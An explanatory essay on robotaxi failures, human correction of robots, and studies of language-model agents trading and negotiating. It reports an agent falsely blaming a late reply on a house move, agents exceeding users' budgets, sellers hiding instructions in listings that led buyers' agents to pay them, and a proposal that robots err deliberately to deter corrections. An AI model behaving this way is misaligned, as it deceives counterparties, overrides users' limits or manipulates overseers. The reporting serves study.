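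Three days after the emergency provisions took effect, Waymo's cars were part of another traffic jam, when more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the Fourth of July fireworks. In a letter quoted in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie mentioned reports that the manual overrides for emergency crews "did not work as designed". Later that month, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews and junctions, according to Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026).

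In November a storm flooded some of the city's streets, and Waymo paused its service again after several robotaxis got stuck and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). That week the state also ordered Waymo off California's freeways, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to incidents at roadworks, not to slow answers from remote staff.

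Marking a region as blacked out doesn't help during a flood or when a crowd leaves a fireworks display, which is a good reason to test how a fleet copes with any event that affects many cars at once. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, proposed extra permits for companies whose fleets grow beyond a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Cummings also wants backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both ideas make sense because a larger fleet can seem better staffed on ordinary days and still have a long queue when many cars need help at once.

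### What a supervisor's silence means

Some supervisors watch the machine and step in when they see a mistake, without waiting to be asked, so other people may take their silence as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* tested when people step in. Sixty participants each watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could grab the arm and guide it at any time.

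The capable version of the robot would succeed in 75% of its attempts if nobody intervened, and the weak version in 25%. The researchers tested each version with predictable, legible and illegible motion (starting towards holes it wasn't going to use), with ten people in each of the six groups. They told participants that the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. In fact, the robot followed preset paths, and everyone received the full payment.

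| | Weak robot | Capable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the correction, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |
| Path remaining at the correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |

People stepped in sooner and more often than necessary with the capable robot, although the researchers had expected them to trust it and let its mistakes pass. The researchers suggest that a good record raises expectations, so people react to the slightest deviation, while they give a weak robot the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness from correcting the weak robot so often seems a less likely explanation, because participants missed more failures in the first half of the experiment than in the second.

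Legible motion didn't significantly change how accurately people judged whether the robot needed help, but with ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The differences in timing are also less certain than they look, because the analysis treats about 1,950 corrections as independent even though many came from the same people. Participants who used more force tended to make more precise corrections, but the relationship was weak, and weakest for the weak robot with legible motion.

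The paper recommends more caution about reading silence as approval when the robot is capable. It reports that 7.1% of the capable robot's uncorrected attempts were heading for failure, against 4.1% of the weak robot's. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. The weak robot was heading for failure in 48 of its 64 attempts. People missed about 5 of those failures and left nearly all of the 16 successes alone, so about a quarter of the uncorrected attempts were heading for failure. The same calculation for the capable robot gives about 1%. By this calculation, silence is good evidence that a capable robot is doing the right thing, but poor evidence that a weak one is.

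It would be risky to apply this to the driver of the Mercedes. Participants had something to correct every few attempts, even with the capable robot, whereas a driver may watch a car behave perfectly for hours and lose focus. The paper also suggests that a capable robot could make occasional harmless mistakes on purpose to discourage needless corrections. That might be tolerable at a workbench, but on the road other people would have to deal with the mistakes too.

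### Dealing with an assistant that has to ask

A seller's counterpart may also have to wait for a person. Suppose a buyer's assistant agrees to pay $300 for the bicycle, subject to its user's approval. The seller should treat this answer as provisional and keep the listing up. If someone else now offers $280 in cash and the seller's only other option is the dealer who pays $220, waiting for the assistant is worth

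300*p* + 220(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the chance that the user approves. This is more than $280 if *p* is above 75%. If there is an even chance that the cash buyer will still be interested later, the seller should wait whenever *p* is above 60%.

To estimate *p*, the seller can record how often provisional agreements turn into sales and how long approval takes. It can also ask what the assistant may settle alone. If the assistant can choose a collection time but not a price, the two can agree on the time while the user considers the price. The seller can also put the price, the bicycle's condition and the delivery terms into one message, so that the user has to approve only once. A user who receives five separate requests will probably stop reading them carefully.

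A provisional agreement can be unfair if it binds only the seller. The user could let the assistant say yes to five sellers and then approve only the best deal, while the other four turn buyers away. A seller can avoid this by setting a deadline and staying free to sell until then, or by charging a small deposit to hold the bicycle.

A seller's deadline should give the user enough time to consider the offer. A bicycle seller who knows that the user usually takes ten minutes to reply could threaten to raise the price after one minute. This might work once, but the user may then approve without reading and return the bicycle when it turns out to be the wrong size. Or they may let the assistant buy without asking, which removes a safeguard.

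Buyers can use delay as a bargaining tactic too. Car dealers sometimes leave the room to "ask the manager", and an assistant could pretend to consult a user who had already approved $300. A signed payment mandate that shows whether the user must still confirm the purchase would make this harder.

Similar advice applies at a dark junction. A taxi waiting for remote staff may look broken down, but it can start moving as soon as they answer, so a driver who goes round it should leave it room to move. Another automated car would do better to take a different route than to stop behind it. If drivers keep taking the waiting taxi's turn, the junction may have changed by the time the staff answer, and the taxi may have to ask again.

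Users can also avoid the wait by letting agents make the final decision, as they did in Project Deal, where agents closed sales without human approval.

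## Markets in which agents trade for people

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic's San Francisco office let copies of the company's model Claude trade their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices and in what style. The researchers turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform, and nobody could step in or approve anything. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods including a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

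The researchers ran three other markets alongside this real one, with the same people and belongings, but nobody carried out their deals. In two of the four markets, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Participants learned about this only after they had filled in a survey.

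### What a stronger agent was worth

| | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 7 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness rating (4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 against 4.06 |

The average price was about $20, so a stronger agent was worth roughly an eighth of the price to the person it represented, whether that person was buying or selling. In one extreme case, a broken folding bicycle sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same seller and buyer both times. Anthropic warns that the estimated price effects may be too high, because people were randomly assigned models but not trading partners.

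People didn't seem to notice the difference, even though the survey showed them their results from all four markets. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. With so few people, this is compatible with no preference or a fairly strong one. The fairness scale ran from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other", so an average near 4 could come from unfair deals in both directions.

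The experiment varied the agents' capability but not their autonomy. All four markets ran unsupervised, so the results can't show whether human approval would have led to better deals. Approval would probably have caught some mistakes, such as when one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The price gap looks harder to catch, because someone who approves a $38 sale can't know that another agent would have got $65. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend running agents this way in the real world.

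While arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, one agent apologised for a late reply and falsely blamed "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. Everyone knew that agents did all the trading, so nobody was misled into thinking they were dealing with a person. In an ordinary market, however, an agent that invents a house move might just as easily invent a deadline or a rival buyer.

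### An advantage for the fastest reply

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which agents act for both customers and businesses. A purchase goes like this:

1. Every agent registers, and the businesses' agents describe what they offer.
2. A customer's agent searches and gets a list of businesses.
3. It messages some of them to ask about prices and extras such as parking.
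4. The businesses' agents answer, and may send a formal proposal with items and prices.
5. The customer's agent pays for one proposal, which completes the sale.

The researchers scored each purchase by its utility to the customer,

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *P* is the price, *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *V* is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average and a table outdoors. *V* is then $22. Paying $10 at a restaurant with outdoor tables gives a utility of $12, while paying $8 at one without them gives −$8. An agent should therefore ask about the tables before it compares prices.

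The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. When the researchers gave each customer's agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total utility. Agents that searched for themselves did worse when they got more results. As the list of restaurants grew from three to 100, total utility fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however long the list was. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted many more as the list grew, but this didn't improve its choices.

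Agents also strongly favoured whichever business answered first. They chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time and almost never the third, which Bansal and colleagues describe as a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In the mildest case, the advantage was only 4.5-fold, with GPT-4.1 choosing the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13%. Taking the first offer does no harm when the offers are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues suspect that this habit helps explain why agents do worse with longer lists, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get an unsuitable proposal first.

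The simulation included no people or supervised assistants, but the bias would presumably disadvantage both because they reply more slowly than autonomous agents. Suppose three sellers have the same kind of bicycle. An autonomous agent offers one for $300 within two seconds, a supervised assistant offers one for $285 after ten minutes, once its owner has approved the price, and a person offers one for $270 after lunch. A buyer's agent that takes the first acceptable offer pays $300, and the two slower sellers lose the sale despite charging less. The bias would favor autonomous agents whether or not they were safe, so the assistant's owner might remove the approval step.

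These were 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. Studies of 2026 models in other kinds of market suggest that some hold out too long instead.

### Agent markets compared with human ones

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both announce prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Stock exchanges work this way. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that people trading like this soon approach the price at which supply equals demand, although each of them knows only their own limit. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, replaced the people with language models. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had limits from $0.75 to $3.25, so six trades at $2 would have produced all the possible gains. Each market lasted five rounds, and the agents shared up to 300 turns per round. The researchers measured how far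 prices strayed with

α = 100 × σ₀ / *P*₀,

where *P*₀ is the equilibrium price of $2 and σ₀ is the standard deviation of actual prices around it.

| Traders | α in round 1 | α in round 5 | Trades per round | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (1962) | 11.8 | 3.5 | 5 to 7 | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 11.7 | 5.5 to 6.2 | 79 to 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 28.1 | 3.3 to 5.4 | 58 to 83% |
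| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 2.2 to 3.8 | 36 to 67% |

GPT-5.4 traded least because its agents mostly improved on the best offer by one cent and then waited for the gap to close. At a cent a turn, closing a $1 gap takes 100 of the 300 turns, and rounds ended while buyers and sellers who could both have gained were still haggling. More turns would probably have helped. A different prompt might have helped too, since the agents had instructions to maximise profit but none on how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading. The comparison with people is rough, because the human figures come from a single session and the models' figures average ten runs. Still, by the last round even the best model's prices were about three times as dispersed as people's. Struski and colleagues caution that they didn't design the experiment to show whether smaller models trade better.

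In other markets, the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs. Suppose a bicycle makes a grinding noise, and only the mechanic can tell whether it needs a small repair or a big one. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated a market like this, in which GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers. In terms of the bicycle, the small repair costs the mechanic 2 and fixes only small problems, while the big repair costs 6 and fixes either kind. Half of all problems are small. A working bicycle is worth 10 to its owner, who gets 1.6 by not going to a mechanic.

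Suppose a rule makes mechanics charge for the repair they actually do. At prices of 5 and 9, both repairs earn them 3, so they gain nothing by cheating, and an honest mechanic leaves the owner with 10 − 7 = 3 on average. At 4 and 7, the small repair earns 2 and the big one only 1. A selfish mechanic then does the small repair every time, which leaves the owner with 5 − 4 = 1, less than staying away. In games with a single round, buyers all accepted prices that averaged 4 and 7, and all refused prices that averaged 5 and 9. They seem to have looked at how low the prices were, not at what the prices would tempt the seller to do. (The refusal happened to be wise, because most of those sellers intended to cheat anyway.)

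Erlei and Meub also ran games of 16 rounds and compared them with an experiment on people by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. The figures below show how much of the possible gain over staying away each market achieved:

| Rules | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 47% | 50% | 89% |
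| Buyers can recognise sellers | 14% | 78% | 19% | 85% |
| Sellers must charge for the repair they do | 34% | 9% | 20% | 75% |
| Both | 46% | 50% | 35% | 83% |

The billing rule more than doubled the gains among people but nearly eliminated them among agents with no stated goal. Letting buyers recognise sellers helped the agents with no stated goal but hurt selfish agents. A regulator relying only on the human results would have chosen badly. Changing one sentence in the sellers' prompt often had a larger effect than changing the rules. Sellers whose prompt didn't mention fairness or total welfare gave the small repair to nearly everyone who needed the big repair, while sellers told to be fair almost never did.

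Agent buyers also crowded towards the same sellers. Sellers who attracted any customers had about three each, compared with 1.5 among people. One likely reason is that the same model played all the buyers, so they reacted to prices in the same way. A market with several different models might be less concentrated.

### People and bots in one market

Markets that mix people and agents are the ones that matter most here, and experiments on them are harder to run. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, describe one from April 2023. In it, 97 researchers traded alongside bots on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the study. The bots were not language models. Each used a simple buying rule, which the team had trained on the outcomes of 402 earlier replications. Traders bought contracts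 on either outcome, and the closing price, between 0 and 1, served as the market's forecast. The average errors were:

| Field (five findings each) | People and bots | Bots only | People only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 0.386 | 0.480 | – |
| Economics | 0.411 | 0.452 | 0.414 |
| Sociology | 0.424 | 0.472 | 0.536 |
| Education | 0.488 | 0.458 | – |
| Marketing | 0.490 | 0.430 | – |
| Psychology | 0.523 | 0.528 | 0.378 |

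The mixed market was more accurate than the bots alone in four of the six fields, but none of these forecasts was very good. A market that always quoted 0.5 would have had an error of 0.5. The bots alone priced all 30 findings between 0.61 and 0.76, in effect predicting that every finding would replicate, and they were right 17 times. The mixed market's prices were on the right side of 0.5 16 times. In the three fields where people also traded alone, the people's average error was slightly lower than the mixed market's (0.443 against 0.453). With five findings per field, chance could explain most of these differences.

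Bots trading alone would have settled on a price after a short series of trades, while people needed the market open all day so they could trade between other tasks. The researchers therefore kept it open for 12 hours and limited how many bots could trade at once, so that the price didn't settle too early. Everyone traded one share at a time, but within each second the software handled the bots' orders before the people's. This probably mattered little over 12 hours, but it would matter in a faster market.

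Businesses already run another kind of mixed market. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. They also describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which language models, acting as suppliers, bargained with human retailers. The results resembled bargaining between people in many ways, but the models behaved consistently only when given an explicit minimum profit.

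### Model, prompt and patience

The owner of an agent can choose its model, the wording of its instructions and how impatient those instructions make it. Liang and Xu tried to separate the effects of these choices in 9,840 negotiations between language models. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. The prompt told both agents that delay would shrink their profit, so that an agreement in round τ was worth

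*U* = δ^(τ − 1) × profit.

The number δ, between 0 and 1, represents patience. A profit of $100 in the third round is worth $81 if δ = 0.9 and $16 if δ = 0.4.

Model strength mainly affected how much the two sides had to share and whether they avoided losses. The weakest group of models accepted a loss-making contract in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group never. Two older models that don't reason step by step made most of these mistakes. The strongest models also took longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds against 2.75 for the weakest. Theory predicts an average of 1.25.

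Patience mainly affected who got the larger share. Buyers got 71% of the gains when they were patient and the seller was not, and 40% when it was the other way round. The main factors together explained only about 15% of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained part. The calculation left out which company had made the model.

Results varied considerably depending on which company made the model. When models bargained with copies of themselves, buyers got 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model kept 27% as a seller when it faced the other companies' strongest models. Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one did better in both roles. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when selling to GPT-5 mini, which earned $680 when selling to GPT-5.2. Project Deal's agents were all versions of Claude, so its finding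 that stronger agents get better prices may hold less reliably between models from different companies.

In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers' items went for about $6 more, but those sellers had asked for about $26 more, which accounted for nearly all of the gap. In Liang and Xu's study, a line in the prompt about an agent's patience mattered a lot. This may be because that line changed what the agent expected to gain by waiting, while "negotiate hard" mostly changes its manner. Their agents were also given each other's patience as a fact of the game, whereas an owner who exaggerates their patience in a real market has to get the other side to believe it.

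Exaggerating an owner's patience didn't always help, even when the other side believed it. When delay hurt the owner moderately, seven of nine seller models earned most if the prompt overstated the owner's patience. When delay hurt the owner little, five of nine buyer models did better if the prompt understated it. An owner would have to test the effect for each model and role.

A stated budget can affect bargaining too. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had nine models, all now old, haggle over real products such as electronics and cars. Buyers with the smallest budgets got discounts almost 9 percentage points larger than those with the biggest, partly because a buyer who can't afford the list price can only close a deal at a discount. But some buyers with plenty of money revealed their budget when the seller asked, and then agreed to pay more than the list price.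 In the same experiments, a weak model buying from DeepSeek-R1 paid 1 to 2% more than another copy of DeepSeek-R1 would have, while a weak model selling to it received 7 to 14% less.

### Caution and legibility in trade

A cautious trading agent needs limits on what it can lose. A limit that appears only in a prompt is unreliable. In Zhu and colleagues' negotiations, GPT-3.5 broke its user's budget about 6% of the time, and even DeepSeek-R1 did so 1.7% of the time. A safer approach is to have the payment system refuse anything above the limit, which a signed mandate allows. The agent also doesn't need to know how much money its user has. Someone with $500 who hopes to pay $280 for a bicycle could set the payment system's limit at $300 and tell the agent to aim for $280 without mentioning the $500.

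The equivalent for a seller is a price floor. If a dealer will always pay $220 for the bicycle, the seller's software can block any sale below that, even if the agent has agreed to it. Liang and Xu recommend this kind of automatic profit check for weaker models. Neither limit protects against a bad purchase at an affordable price. In Bansal and colleagues' market, some businesses hid instructions to buyers' agents in their descriptions, and several models, including GPT-4o, often sent all their payments to those businesses.

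Waiting for a rival offer is another form of caution, and it can cost money. Suppose a shop offers a buyer's agent a reconditioned bicycle for $280 within two seconds. The agent has also asked a rival shop, whose assistant needs its owner's approval and has a 60% chance of replying within the hour. Its price is equally likely to be $240, $270 or $300. If the agent ends up with neither offer, it has to buy a new bicycle for $350. After an hour, it pays on average:

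| | First offer still open | First offer gone |
|---|---|---|
| Rival replies (60%) | $263.33 | $270 |
| Rival doesn't reply (40%) | $280 | $350 |
| **Average** | **$270** | **$302** |

Let *d* be the chance that the first offer disappears within the hour, and suppose the delay costs the user $2. Waiting then costs 270 + 32*d* + 2 dollars on average, which is less than $280 if *d* is below 25%. If *d* is 40%, waiting costs about $285, so the agent should buy immediately. If the first shop promises to hold its price for an hour, *d* is zero and waiting saves $8, so the agent should ask for that promise before it decides. It should also stop waiting when the hour is up, or it may never buy at all, like the GPT-5.4 traders who never closed a deal.

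A buyer's agent can make itself easier to understand by stating early what it may agree to without consulting its user. A seller's agent can go further and publish its goal. Erlei and Meub describe an earlier experiment by Erlei in which human sellers handed their decisions to a language model with a goal that customers could read. Sellers who cared about their customers won business from selfish ones this way. When customers couldn't read the goal, they trusted language models less than human sellers.

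A cooling-off period would let the user cancel after the agent has closed a deal, but the seller couldn't treat the sale as final until the period ended. If users cancel 5% of purchases and each cancellation costs a shop $20, the shop loses an average of $1 per sale, which is tolerable on a $280 bicycle but not on a $3 bag of ping-pong balls. A small cancellation fee, like the deposit on a provisional agreement, would discourage agents from making purchases that their users don't expect to keep. The agent should tell the seller about the cooling-off period before the seller turns away other buyers.

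### Better agents or better rules

An owner can make one agent patient and honest, but its results still depend on how everyone else's agents behave. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested how much a market's rules affect the results. Five agents on one side, such as job seekers, had to pair up with five on the other, such as companies. In some markets they negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. In others they submitted rankings, and a fixed procedure matched them.

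The best-known procedure is deferred acceptance. Each job seeker applies to their favourite company. Each company provisionally keeps the applicant it likes best and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until no one is rejected. The result is stable, meaning no job seeker and company would both prefer each other to their own matches. Job seekers can't gain by submitting a false ranking.

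The procedures generally produced more stable and more efficient matches than free negotiation. Agents also reported their true preferences much more often than people do. In a comparable human experiment, 45 to 55% of participants were truthful under deferred acceptance. A textbook would recommend truthfulness under that procedure, so the models may have recalled the advice. Recall can't be the whole explanation, because another procedure that makes truthfulness the best strategy didn't always produce more truthful rankings than one that doesn't guarantee this.

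Procedures like these also remove the reward for speed, as long as the deadline leaves everyone enough time. An assistant that needs an hour to consult its user can submit the same ranking as an agent that answers in a second. A bicycle market could similarly collect offers until six o'clock and show them to the buyer's agent all at once, in random order. Someone who needs a bicycle by noon would find this inconvenient, so the marketplace might let buyers choose a shorter window. A marketplace rule still seems a better remedy for first-proposal bias than asking each developer to fix it, because a slow seller can't choose which model its customers use.

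Rules are less reliable when the problem is dishonesty. In Erlei and Meub's single-round games, a liability rule that forced sellers to fix the buyer's problem brought every buyer into the market, whatever goal the sellers had. But such a rule is hard to enforce when nobody can prove what needed fixing. Honest agents would make the rule unnecessary, but no business would keep running them at a loss. Sellers told to maximise the total payoff of both sides charged so little that they lost money over the 16 rounds.

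Rules and conduct may work best together. Without rules or a way to recognise sellers, fair sellers earned nothing on average, while selfish ones earned 1.3 per round. When sellers had to charge for the repair they did, the fair ones earned 0.85 and the selfish ones 0.54. The billing rule, which did so little for the other agents, therefore made fairness more profitable than selfishness. However, each of these markets had only fair sellers or only selfish ones, so a fair seller might still lose its customers to a cheaper, dishonest rival in a mixed market.
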